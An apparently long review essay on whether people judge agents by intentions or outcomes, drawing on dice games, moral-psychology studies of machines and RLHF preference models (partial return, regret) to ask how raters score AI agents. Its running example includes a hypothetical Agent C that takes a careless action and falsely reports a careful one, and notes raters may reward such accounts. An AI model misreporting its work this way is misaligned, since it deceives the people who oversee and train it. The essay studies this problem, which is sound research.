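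Other research on rewarding good intentions is mixed. Cushman and colleagues cite one experiment that agrees with theirs and another in which intentions affected both rewards and punishments. In *Mental states*, a review of when people take intentions into account, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) conclude that praise usually depends less on intent than blame does. People blame someone much less for a bad result that was beyond their control, but they don't reduce their praise in the same way for a good one. Still, people find a helpful act more praiseworthy if they think the motive was a real wish to help rather than self-interest.

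The game also has an important limit as evidence about AI, because responders knew for certain which die the allocator had chosen. Allocators showed their intentions through that choice, and none could roll the selfish die and claim to have rolled the fair one. It was as if responders had a reliable log in the disk example, so the intention they attributed matched the quality of the decision. The results therefore provide little evidence about Agent C, which takes the careless action and reports the careful one.

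### Keeping a partner or finding another

People can respond to bad treatment by punishing the person responsible or by no longer dealing with them. Researchers call the first *partner control*, which means trying to change a partner's behaviour with rewards and penalties, and the second *partner choice*, which means keeping a partner or finding a new one. Rating an AI to train it resembles partner control, while rating it to decide whether to use it resembles partner choice.

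Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, compared how people reward partners with how they choose them, using a simpler version of the dice game. The allocator divided $4 using either a selfish die, with a two-thirds chance of keeping everything, or a fair die, with a two-thirds chance of an even split. One group of 31 responders could add or subtract up to $2. Another 31 decided whether to play the next round with the same allocator or a new one.

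| What the responder decided | Used the allocator's intention | Used the outcome | Used neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much to reward or punish | 14 of 31 | 14 of 31 | 12 of 31 |
| Whether to keep the partner | 24 of 31 | 8 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Some responders used both, so the rows add up to more than 31. Intention and outcome mattered about equally for rewards and punishments, but people deciding whether to keep a partner mostly looked at which die the allocator chose. This makes sense, because that choice is a better guide to the next round than the number rolled.

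The comparison is less certain because its result depends on whether the analysis includes the 12 people who used neither intentions nor outcomes. Nine of them always gave the full $2, and one explained, "It didn’t affect me, so why not be generous". The two groups differ significantly only in their use of outcomes if these 12 are excluded, and only in their use of intentions if they are included. Martin and Cushman then added the allocators, who had also said what they would do as responders. With 116 people, both differences were significant whether or not those who used neither were included, although half of the answers were now hypothetical.

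A much larger study confirmed only part of this result. *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* (Loustau, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) mainly tested whether people treat their own group more leniently, but it used nearly the same game. In the second experiment, 600 online participants decided either whether to take 30 cents from the other player or whether to reject that player. Because both decisions were now yes or no, the researchers could compare them directly.

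| What the other player chose, and the result | Punished | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fair option, even split | 10% | 4% |
| Fair option, uneven split | 48% | 45% |
| Selfish option, even split | 18% | 44% |
| Selfish option, uneven split | 63% | 87% |

Choosing the selfish option raised the chance of punishment by about 12 percentage points on average, and the chance of rejection by about 41. Intention therefore mattered much more when people were choosing partners than when they were punishing, as in 2015. An uneven split raised both chances by about 42 points, so people gave the outcome about the same weight in both cases.

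The middle two rows are the most useful for comparing good intentions with good results. People punished the fair but unlucky player more often than the selfish but lucky one (48% versus 18%), but rejected the two about equally often when choosing partners. The first experiment, which had 659 participants, also found little difference in partner choice. In the 2015 game, however, responders strongly favoured the fair player when choosing partners. Loustau and colleagues don't explain the difference and call for more research. Their samples were about ten times as large, so their estimate of the outcome's effect on partner choice is probably better.

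Good intentions can raise trust and punishment at the same time. *Why we forgive what can't be controlled* (Martin and Cushman, 2016) uses stories about people who choose the better of two options and get a bad result. In one, a doctor chooses a treatment with a 66% chance of success over one with a 33% chance, even though the doctor could publish a prestigious paper if the treatment failed. The treatment fails. In another version, the patient is allergic to the worse treatment, so the doctor has to give the better one.

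Participants thought the doctor who chose freely had the better moral character, with an average rating of 3.23 against 3.99 on a scale from 1 (great) to 9 (horrible). But they also assigned that doctor slightly more punishment, 2.53 against 2.18 on another nine-point scale. The difference in punishment appeared in all four experiments that tested it. In related experiments, participants also thought the doctor with a choice had done more to cause the bad result. Having a choice let the doctor show good intentions, but it also made the doctor seem more responsible for the failure.

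### Why people punish accidents

Cushman and his co-authors suggest that people punish accidents because punishment teaches. If a neighbour keeps damaging your fence without knowing it, an angry response can lead them to take more care. Teaching only works on people who have some control over what they do, which fits the extra $2.12 in the dice game. This would also give people less reason to weigh outcomes when choosing a partner, since someone who is about to leave has nothing to gain from teaching.

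Cushman and colleagues also suggest, much as Baron and Hershey did, that judging by outcomes protects people from deception.

The teaching explanation fits these games poorly because nobody in them had anything to learn. The players were anonymous, and responders who could punish wouldn't meet the same allocator again. In the 2015 game, an allocator who chose the fair die had already made the fairest choice available, so a penalty could only discourage that choice. Martin and Cushman accept this, but argue that the urge to punish developed in lasting relationships, where it usually did some good, and that it misfires in a laboratory. This may be true, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because it can account for punishment whether or not teaching is possible.

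The 2024 results are a bigger problem for the idea that people count outcomes in order to teach. If they do, outcomes should matter less when people choose a partner, but in the larger study they didn't. Loustau and colleagues propose instead that people often punish as a group, and that a group may not know what someone intended. This would explain why intention matters less when people punish than when they choose a partner, even if outcomes matter equally in both cases. Their experiments didn't test this explanation either.

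The reasoning behind partner control fits raters better than it fits the people in the games, because training an AI really is teaching. A low mark could be useful when a loss reveals a risk that nobody knew about. But if Agent A took the safest available course, a low mark for bad luck discourages the right behaviour, just as a penalty does for an allocator who rolled the fair die.

### From the outcome back to the intention

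The dice made intentions unusually easy to see. In ordinary life people have to infer them, and the outcome affects what they infer. Kupfer and colleagues call this "backwards inference". A harmful result makes observers more inclined to condemn, and they then decide the person was reckless or meant to cause harm.

In Joshua Knobe's experiments, people judged that a harmful side effect on the environment was intentional, but that a helpful one was not. People's existing views of someone's character similarly influence their judgments. Mark Alicke told participants about a driver who was speeding home and caused an accident. Participants thought worse of the driver's state of mind if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, although the driving and the accident were the same.

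The effects of intention and outcome are hard to separate in ordinary ratings when raters infer intention backwards from the outcome. Suppose a rater gives an agent a low mark after a data loss and explains that it was careless. The rating appears to depend on the agent's perceived intention, but the rater might have thought the same agent careful if the files had survived. As the earlier calculation showed, inferring carelessness from the loss is reasonable for a rater without a log, but not for one with a complete log.

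People also rely less on intentions when they are short of time or attention. In experiments that Kupfer and colleagues review, people doing a second mental task at the same time could still tell accidents from deliberate harm, but they judged the accidents more harshly. Most of these experiments used short, clear stories or cartoons, and real cases are often harder to interpret. A paid rater with a long agent log and a quota to meet may therefore give the visible result more weight than the participants did, though none of the studies involved rating AI.

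Kupfer and colleagues explain the whole pattern in terms of costs and benefits. People consider intentions when the extra accuracy is worth the effort and the social risk, and otherwise rely more on outcomes. This fits the evidence they collect, from children's judgments to strict-liability laws, under which a court can convict or fine someone without proof of a guilty state of mind. But so many things count as costs or benefits that the theory could accommodate almost any result. It is more useful for identifying what might change a rater's judgment than for predicting how much the judgment would change.

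### Ratings for training and ratings for selection

The experiments suggest that people should give more weight to outcomes, relative to intentions, when they rate an AI to reward or penalize it during training than when they rate it to decide which system to use. For example, a user who gives an agent a thumbs-down for losing a folder would be reacting mostly to the loss, while a manager choosing an agent for the office would give more weight to whether it had checked the backup.

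This extrapolation from people judging people could fail in several ways. Responders in the games had won or lost their own money, whereas a paid rater usually loses nothing when an agent fails. Raters may also attribute intentions to software less readily than to people. And the purpose of a rating isn't always obvious to the person giving it. In RLHF, raters typically say which of two answers is better, which feels like choosing, even though their judgment is used as a training signal. If raters respond to the form of the question and not to how their judgment will be used, comparisons collected for training might show the same pattern as partner choice.

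The wording of the question could also affect ratings. Cushman's participants gave outcomes very different weights depending on whether he asked about wrongness or punishment. Raters might therefore focus on the missing check if asked "Did the agent do anything wrong?" and on the lost files if asked "How much should we penalize this run?" Developers could easily test this by having two groups of raters judge the same runs, with each group answering one of the questions.

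A small addition to the experiment proposed earlier, in which raters read an agent's log with a randomly assigned ending, would test the main prediction. Researchers would also randomly vary whether the agent checked the backup, and tell half the raters that their scores will train the agent and the other half that their scores will decide whether a company uses it. Both statements should be true, and all raters should use the same scale, because different response formats made the 2015 results hard to compare.

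If the prediction is right, checking the backup will raise scores more among raters choosing an agent than among raters training one. The experiment would also help settle the disagreement between the two partner studies. The 2015 results imply that losing the files will lower scores less among the raters choosing an agent, while the 2024 results imply that it will lower them by about the same amount in both groups. Another version could replace the log with the agent's own message and include Agent C, to test whether raters choosing an agent give as much weight to a stated intention as the players gave to the choice of a die.

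## Whether people attribute intentions to machines when judging them

In the dice games, players could see what a partner had tried to do, and many cared about it, especially when choosing whom to play with again. Raters might not judge software this way. If they don't think of an AI as trying to do anything, seeming well-meaning will barely improve its ratings, which should depend mainly on results. The best-known research on how people judge machines reaches roughly that conclusion, but in other experiments people were quite willing to call a robot reckless. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people reading a short description of a machine rather than rating real AI output.

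### Harm, intention and wrongness

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, ran more than 80 experiments with a total of 5,904 people in the United States. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in whether a person or a machine acted. In one scenario, the operator of an excavator accidentally digs up a grave. In others, a falling tree causes a car accident, or whoever handles a university's admissions discriminates against some applicants. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about people or about machines, with 150 to 200 participants in each condition.

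In most scenarios, participants rated how harmful the action was, how intentional it was, and how wrong it was. Harm and intention ran from 0 (none) to 1 (extreme). Wrongness ran from 0 (extremely right) through 0.5 (neither) to 1 (extremely wrong). Hidalgo and colleagues used more than 27,000 responses to estimate how perceived harm ($H$) and perceived intention ($I$) together predict wrongness ($W$). Leaving out the constants, their equations are

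$$W_{\text{machine}} = 0.345H - 0.168I + 0.303HI$$

$$W_{\text{human}} = 0.182H - 0.163I + 0.513HI$$

The last term multiplies harm by intention, so intention can matter more when an action is more harmful. Each equation describes a surface above a square whose sides are harm and intention. The machine surface rises mainly along the harm side, while the human surface rises mainly towards the corner where both are high. The table shows how this affects the ratings.

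| Change in how the action looks | Change in wrongness, machine | Change in wrongness, human |
|---|---|---|
| From harmless to extremely harmful, if unintentional | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| From harmless to extremely harmful, if fully intentional | +0.65 | +0.70 |
| From unintentional to fully intentional, if harmless | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| From unintentional to fully intentional, if extremely harmful | +0.14 | +0.35 |

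In an accident, harm raises people's ratings of how wrong the action was almost twice as much for a machine as for a person. When an action is extremely harmful, thinking it was deliberate makes it seem much worse if a person did it, but only a little worse if a machine did. (The negative figures presumably arise because people give more credit for a good deed done on purpose.) Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge "humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes."

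This is too strong as a summary of the equations. Intention matters less for machines, but according to the book, the interaction between intention and harm is statistically significant for machines too. Hidalgo went further in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, writing that intent is irrelevant when people judge machines. People also judge each other by harm, which on its own explained more than 40% of the variation in wrongness for both humans and machines. Intention on its own explained at most 2%.

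Perceived harm can also reflect more than the outcome. Participants rated how harmful the action or decision was, and a decision can seem harmful because it was risky. Someone might call Agent B's unchecked deletion harmful even if the files survived. The large effect of harm may therefore partly reflect decision quality. The equations can't separate decision quality from outcome because they mostly compare different scenarios rather than the same action with different results.

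The equations also treat harm and intention as independent of who acted, although participants rated both differently for humans and machines. Hidalgo and colleagues call this a "heroic assumption", meaning one that even its users would consider untrue.

One of those differences, which may matter as much as the equations, is that participants tended to see human actions as either clearly deliberate or clearly accidental, but put most machine actions somewhere in between. After the accident with the falling tree, they thought the self-driving car had acted more intentionally than the human driver. So people did attribute intentions to machines, but those intentions varied so little that they could do little to distinguish a good machine from a bad one.

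This may help explain why people are harsher on machines in some situations and on humans in others. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review that includes this research, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) report that people generally blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but are less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a person does. They suggest that people may suspect only the person of discriminating on purpose. They add that it isn't clear whether the crash result holds outside driving.

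### Describing a machine as able to plan

Psychologists often distinguish two mental capacities that people see in others: *agency*, the capacity to plan and act, and *experience*, the capacity to feel. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested whether people would judge a machine more as they judge a human if it seemed to have more agency or experience. They recruited 719 people in the UK and kept 625 valid responses. Participants read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. The researchers changed a few words to present the machine as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. Participants rated Alice's actions in nine scenarios, most of them from the book.

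The book's contrast between humans and machines reappeared in a milder form. At the median level of harm (0.4), going from no intention to full intention raised wrongness ratings by 0.46 for the human Alice and by 0.28, about 60% as much, for the machines.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted separate equations for machines with low and high agency. Again leaving out the constant, these are

$$W_{\text{low agency}} = 0.380H + 0.222I$$

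$$W_{\text{high agency}} = 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI$$

At the median levels of harm and intention, higher agency reduced the effect of harm from 0.38 to 0.28 and increased the effect of intention from 0.22 to 0.35. The average gap between the wrongness predicted for the machine and for the human Alice shrank from 0.068 to 0.030, both small on a scale from 0 to 1. No effect of experience was statistically significant in both versions of the analysis, so the researchers left experience out of the equations.

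There is better evidence that agency reduces the effect of harm than that it increases the effect of intention. To get these short equations, Zhang and colleagues dropped every estimate that wasn't significant in both versions. One of the dropped estimates was negative, and including it cancels almost all of the increase in intention's effect at the median level of harm. In the second version, which allows for stable differences between participants, higher agency reduces the effect of intention by about 0.16 at that level. Higher agency reduces the effect of harm in both versions. Telling people that a machine can plan probably makes them focus less on the damage, but it may not make them pay more attention to what the machine intended.

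### A robot that knew the risk

These studies asked people how intentional an action seemed. Researchers can learn more about the effect of a machine's apparent state of mind by varying it, as Stuart and Kneer (2021) did in *Guilty Artificial Minds* with 513 people in the United States. In their story, Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the local groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a company, or an AI robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody suffers. Each participant read one of the twelve combinations.

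What Jarvis knew affected people's judgments far more than the result, which depended on the weather. After allowing for the other factors, knowledge explained about 19% of the remaining variation in wrongness ratings and 22% in blame ratings, while the result explained about 2% and 0.2%. Knowledge had a similar effect on wrongness whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot, which suggests that people don't judge machines mainly by outcomes. Cushman's participants also gave results little weight when judging wrongness, but they gave them more when setting punishments, which Stuart and Kneer didn't ask about.

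People may say that a robot "knew" something only as a figure of speech, as when they say that a car doesn't want to start. To check, Stuart and Kneer let participants rate more cautious descriptions, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not favor the cautious wording more for the robot than for the human. They saw the robot as reckless but not malicious. They were less willing to say that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water, and average agreement with that statement was below the midpoint for all three kinds of agent.

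As mentioned earlier, people in this experiment also blamed the robot less when its action caused harm, though the effect was only just significant when the robot knew the risk and not significant when it didn't. Participants who read that people had fallen ill were also less inclined to say that the robot had known about the risk. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after serious harm people want to find a responsible human, and so play down the robot's guilt. They warn that an AI trained on such feedback could learn to prefer riskier actions.

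In a similar experiment, the same two researchers told 347 people that the robot was aware of a 20% chance of pollution and used the fertilizer anyway (Kneer and Stuart, 2021, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*). Whether anyone was harmed again had no significant effect on how much participants blamed the robot or how wrong they thought its action was.

Participants' judgments did depend on how capable the robot seemed. The simplest version had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar", but not "pollution" or "human health", and it couldn't reason about what people think. A second version had all of these concepts and could reason about what people think, and a third also had something like emotions. Participants blamed the simplest robot less and gave it much lower ratings for knowing that it was endangering people, although they had read that it was aware of the risk. Adding emotions made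 no further difference. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that agency affects people's judgments of a machine more than experience does.

The fertilizer experiments are better evidence about cause and effect than the book's equations, because the researchers varied the robot's knowledge and the result independently. But they used only one story, which described what the robot knew. Kneer and Stuart suggest that such descriptions may encourage people to attribute mental states to a machine. Many of the book's scenarios say little about what the machine knew, which may be why people's judgments of them depended so much on harm. If so, people do consider a machine's state of mind, but rely on the harm when they know little about it.

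### Who foresaw the harm

People can also work out what a machine knew from what it chose to do. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 50 people read about a user who tells an AI to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's ability to foresee the harm at 67.9 on average and the user's at 38.1. They also blamed the AI more, rating it 78.4 and the user 45.

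People thought the AI understood the consequences less well when the user, rather than the AI, had chosen the method. In a second experiment, some participants read the same story, while others read that the user had specifically told the AI to hack the accounts. The AI did the same thing in both versions, but its score for foresight was about 69 in the first group and 52 in the second. The user's score rose from 42 to 81.

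People attributed foresight to whoever chose the harmful method, but rather more of it to a human than to an AI. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the accounts, the human scored about 80 for foresight and the AI about 32. People also blamed a human hacker more than an AI hacker, by about 94 to 74.

Raters may also think about the people who built the machine. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 US adults a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. Each participant judged a repairman, a robot, a robot "programmed by the company's engineers", or the engineers themselves.

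| Who participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People's answers about the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question. This is weak evidence against Hidalgo and colleagues' claim that their principle explains why people prefer machines to weigh consequences. Hidalgo and colleagues also found only a slight, non-significant difference when they repeated an earlier trolley experiment with 200 people. But Chen and Xie didn't ask about blame, where earlier research had found larger differences between humans and robots.

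Mentioning the programmers made people about 10 percentage points less willing to let the robot divert the train. Chen and Xie suggest that programming makes the choice a standing policy instead of a tragic exception, or that people object to delegating such a decision to a machine. They didn't measure attributed intention. But most people who rate AI know that a company trained it, and some may credit a considerate message to that training rather than to any concern the AI has. Others may forget about the company while they read.

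### From a description to the AI's own words

Everyone in these experiments judged a machine from someone else's description of it. Zhang and colleagues note that their findings concern people who read about machines, not people in direct contact with them. Chen and Xie add that a written scenario leaves out cues such as a machine's voice or the fluency of its conversation, which can affect how people judge it. A scenario also normally states the facts, such as that Jarvis didn't know about the pollution, and readers have no reason to doubt them.

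People who rate a language model are usually reading something the model wrote, often in the first person. A sentence such as "I checked the backup first so that you wouldn't lose anything" presents a goal, a belief and a plan. Raters therefore don't have to work out what the model was trying to do, though the account they read may not be true. A reasoning trace can contain many more such statements.

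Such text might lead raters to judge an AI more as they would judge a person. It may make the AI seem to have more agency by showing it weighing options, making plans and holding back from a risky step. Zhang and colleagues reduced the weight people gave to harm with only a few words about a machine's abilities. The text may also lead raters to see larger differences in intention between AIs. Hidalgo and colleagues' participants saw most machines as moderately intentional, perhaps because they had little evidence of what the machines intended. Raters have much more evidence when they read one agent's careful explanation and another's careless one.

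The book's equations give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose an agent has lost some files, which a rater considers quite harmful ($H = 0.8$). The rater reads the agent's message and concludes that the loss was an accident, so perceived intention falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Wrongness then falls by 0.03 under the machine equation and by 0.10 under the human one. The inputs are invented, and the equations describe correlations, but they show why Agent C would gain more from its false sentence when raters treat it like a person.

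People may attribute intentions to machines when judging them, but the nearest evidence is indirect. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, showed 975 US participants pictures and two-sentence descriptions of various AI systems, animals and objects. Participants generally rated the AI systems as having low to moderate agency and very little experience. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. But the paper also describes an experiment by Jacobs and others in which people rated ChatGPT's agency and experience higher after reading its replies to three short prompts. So a small amount of a model's own text can make it seem more like a mind. Whether this also changes how much weight people give to intentions and results is a separate question.

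Who readers think wrote a text may affect how they judge it, even when they can read the whole text. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of online comments, some of which contained fallacies. Readers who thought a human had written the comments gave the fallacious ones an average of about 3.4 out of 5, compared with about 2.5 from those who thought an AI had written them and 2.4 from those told nothing about the author. The comments were the same in each case, so the label affected the ratings. These readers were judging arguments, not an agent's conduct, but the result suggests that raters who know they are reading an AI's work may give it less benefit of the doubt than they would give a person.

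Being judged like a person can also be a disadvantage. In the fertilizer experiments, the more capable robots got more blame, and so did the robots that knew about the risk, even when nothing went wrong. Suppose Agent A checks the backup, then honestly writes that there is still a small chance the backup is damaged. This shows that Agent A knew about a risk and took it anyway. Agent B takes a risk twenty times as large and never mentions it. A rater who sees only the two messages might well judge Agent A to be the reckless one.

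## Whether raters of behaviour prefer good decisions or good results

People who watch an agent act, without reading anything it wrote, can judge it by its decisions or by its results. Researchers who train agents on human comparisons have expressed each way of judging as a formula and tested which better predicts people's choices. This evidence is closer to RLHF than evidence from stories about robots, because participants watched behaviour and researchers trained reward models on their choices. But the participants watched a cartoon van or dog in a simple game make moves that researchers had scripted or picked at random, rather than rating real AI output.

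### Rewards, values and advantage

The formulas come from reinforcement learning, which breaks a task into *states* (the situations an agent can be in), *actions* (what it can do in each state) and *rewards* (a number for how good each step was). The *value* of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it always makes the best choice. For example, if a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1 because it uses fuel, the value of its state is −5.

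If the van drives one step the wrong way, it pays 1 and is then six steps from its destination, so the best total it can still get is −7. This is the *action value*, $Q^*(s,a)$, the total to expect from taking an action and making the best choices afterwards. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The wrong turn has an advantage of −2. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage.

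### Three models of a preference

Each model of preference scores stretches of behaviour, then uses the formula from the first section to turn the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one stretch to the other. The models differ only in what the score measures.

| Model | Score for a stretch of behaviour |
|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r_t$ |
| Change in expected return | $\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ |
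| Regret (lower is better) | $\sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$ |

*Partial return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collected while the rater was watching. *Change in expected return* also counts how much the agent's expected future reward rose or fell. *Regret* adds up how far each action fell short of the best one available, so it equals the negative of the total advantage. The van's partial return is −2 whether it drives two steps the wrong way or two steps the right way, but its regret is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second.

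Only regret leaves out luck, because it scores an action by its average result over everything that could have happened, while the other two measures use what did happen. In a task without chance, regret equals the change in expected return with the sign reversed.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the regret model when nearly all research on learning from comparisons assumed partial return. According to *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a model between the two, most work still assumes partial return.

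### A winning lottery ticket

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with probability 0.001. The average payout is 0.1, so buying a ticket loses 0.9 on average and the best choice is not to buy.

| | Bought and won | Bought and lost | Didn't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 99 | −1 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | 99 | −1 | 0 |
| Regret | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Under the first two models, a rater who compares the winner with someone who didn't buy will almost certainly prefer the winner. Under the regret model, the rater prefers not buying with a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.9})$, or about 0.71, whether the ticket won or lost. Preferring the winner would be outcome bias if the rater was asked about the decision, but not if the rater was asked which result was better.

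Comparing results also reveals little about whether a gamble is worth taking. If the prize rose to 2,000, buying a ticket would gain 1 on average and become the best choice. Raters who judged by results would still prefer a win to not buying, and not buying to a loss. Knox and colleagues prove this for a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is more than 10. But raters who always prefer the better result give the same answers whether the win is 9 or 11, so no number of comparisons can show which choice is best. The proof doesn't cover raters who sometimes make mistakes, because they make fewer when the gap between results is larger, so their error rate gives some information about the size of the gap.

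In the disk example, the user discovers the loss only later, so partial return and change in expected return differ. Suppose checking the backup subtracts 0.1 from the return for the time it takes, the folder has to be deleted, and losing the files subtracts 10 when the user looks for them. A rater judges the run before then but knows whether the files survived.

| Run | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
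|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (checks), files survive | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Agent A (checks), files lost | −0.1 | −9.9 | 0 |
| Agent B (doesn't check), files survive | 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Agent B (doesn't check), files lost | 0 | −9.8 | 1.8 |

Agent B scores slightly higher on partial return because it didn't spend time checking. Change in expected return depends almost entirely on whether the files survived. Only regret ranks both of Agent A's runs above both of Agent B's. Over many runs, the average change in expected return is 0 for Agent A and −1.8 for Agent B. These averages equal the agents' regrets with the sign reversed.

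Knox and colleagues use a different example to argue against partial return. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In another, a car that was about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second car's driving. This is a good objection to partial return, but it doesn't show that people ignore luck, because change in expected return also favours the second car.

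### The delivery game

In 2022, Knox and colleagues tested the models on the choices of people who had learned a game in which a van drives around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each step cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants then saw pairs of short paths and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or ever preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't, which left 1,812 choices by 50 people.

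Each model's error was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what people chose. Guessing would score 0.69, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 50% for the actual choice. Partial return scored 0.62 (about 54%) and regret scored 0.57 (about 57%). Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well.

A second test, which didn't rely on the whole formula, looked at pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the path that improved the van's prospects more, so they were looking beyond the rewards on the screen. With small sets of human choices, reward models that assumed people judge by regret led to nearly the best possible driving more often than those that assumed partial return. With large sets, both assumptions worked.

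### Changing what raters see, learn or are asked

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same game to test whether they could change which model people followed. In one experiment, they showed people each path's partial return or its regret. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it. They then repeated the training experiment but had participants choose in a new game about a spaceship.

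The fourth experiment changed only the question raters were asked. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should favour partial return, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should favour regret.

The table shows how often people chose the path that each model scored as better.

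| What changed | People (changed / control) | Model it should favour | Choices that fit the model (control → changed) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | 39 / 42 | Partial return | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes |
| Displayed the number | 43 / 42 | Regret | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes |
| Taught the rule | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes |
| Taught the rule | 10 / 10 | Regret | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes |
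| Taught the rule, then changed game | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes |
| Taught the rule, then changed game | 10 / 10 | Regret | 72.9% → 72.6% | No |
| Changed the question | 9 / 9 | Partial return | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes |
| Changed the question | 9 / 9 | Regret | 69.9% → 68.7% | No |
| Changed the question, game with chance | 10 / 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8% → 69.4% | No |
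| Changed the question, game with chance | 10 / 10 | Regret | 65.9% → 61.2% | No |

Displaying a number had the largest effect on regret, but developers can't do this in practice because they don't know the true rewards, which is why they collect ratings. Changing the question is much easier. Asking about immediate outcomes made people's choices fit partial return more often, while asking about decision-making had no detectable effect. Perhaps people were already judging the paths roughly that way, since their choices fit regret about 70% of the time even with the neutral question. But with nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

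People also seemed to find the regret rule more sensible. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those who learned it gave it 6.3 on average, while those who learned the partial return rule gave that 4.2. But the regret rule is harder to apply. In the experiment that switched games, the regret group found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect mental fatigue is why this group's training had no effect in the new game.

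These experiments give some support to the earlier suggestion that the wording of a question can shift raters' attention between the decision and the result. Developers can apparently get raters to look only at immediate results by asking them to, but may need to do more than change the question to get better judgments of decisions.

### Where luck comes in

Despite the success of the regret model, most of these experiments can't show that people prefer good decisions to good results, because their games had no element of chance. The van always went where it was steered, so a better decision always led to a better position. A rater who cared only about decisions would therefore make the same choices as one who cared only about rewards and final positions.

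To make the regret rule easier to learn, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants to add the score so far to the largest possible future increase, and to prefer the path with the higher total. This gives the same answers as regret in a game without chance, but someone who applied it to the lottery would choose the winning ticket.

The fifth experiment added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one was a good decision when the van was far from the destination but a bad one when it was close, so a bad decision could now lead to a good result by luck. One group answered the question about decision-making, and another answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", a wording that should favour change in expected return.

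Neither question significantly changed how well people's choices fitted the model it was meant to favour. The "start with" question significantly shifted choices on one measure, but towards regret, which the researchers hadn't intended. With the neutral question, 67.8% of choices fitted change in expected return and 65.9% fitted regret. This comparison is the only direct evidence in these studies on whether people count luck, and a difference of about two percentage points among ten people is too small to show whether they do. The two models also make the same prediction for any pair of paths in which neither van enters a tunnel, so those pairs couldn't show which model fits better.

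A comparison would be much more informative if both vans entered the same tunnel from the same place and only one had a lucky exit. A rater who follows regret should have no preference between them. In the medical cases and roulette games described earlier, outcomes affected people's judgments even when they knew the odds, which suggests that many people would have a preference here. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can express either kind of preference, depending on their training and on how researchers ask.

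Participants also had unusually good information. They had learned the true rewards and practised the game, and they could see the whole map. The question experiment excluded 33 of 60 people, mostly because they hadn't understood the task well enough or had chosen to hit a sheep. People who rate a coding agent may disagree about what a good result is, and may not know what the best action would have been. The regret model assumes that raters can recognize good decisions. When they can't, they will probably rely more on the result.

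### Good decisions and good intentions

Regret measures how good a choice was, not why the agent made it. A van on the shortest route has zero regret whether it is planning its route or blindly repeating a list of turns. Agents B and C both have a regret of 1.8 because the example doesn't reward honesty. Evidence for the regret model is therefore not evidence that raters reward good intentions, and the van in these experiments didn't express any.

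People's moral judgments can differ sharply from regret. In Cushman's poppy-seed story, a runner's attempt to poison a rival has almost no regret if the rewards count only harm to the rival, because the seeds were harmless. Yet most participants sentenced the runner to prison even when the rival was unhurt.

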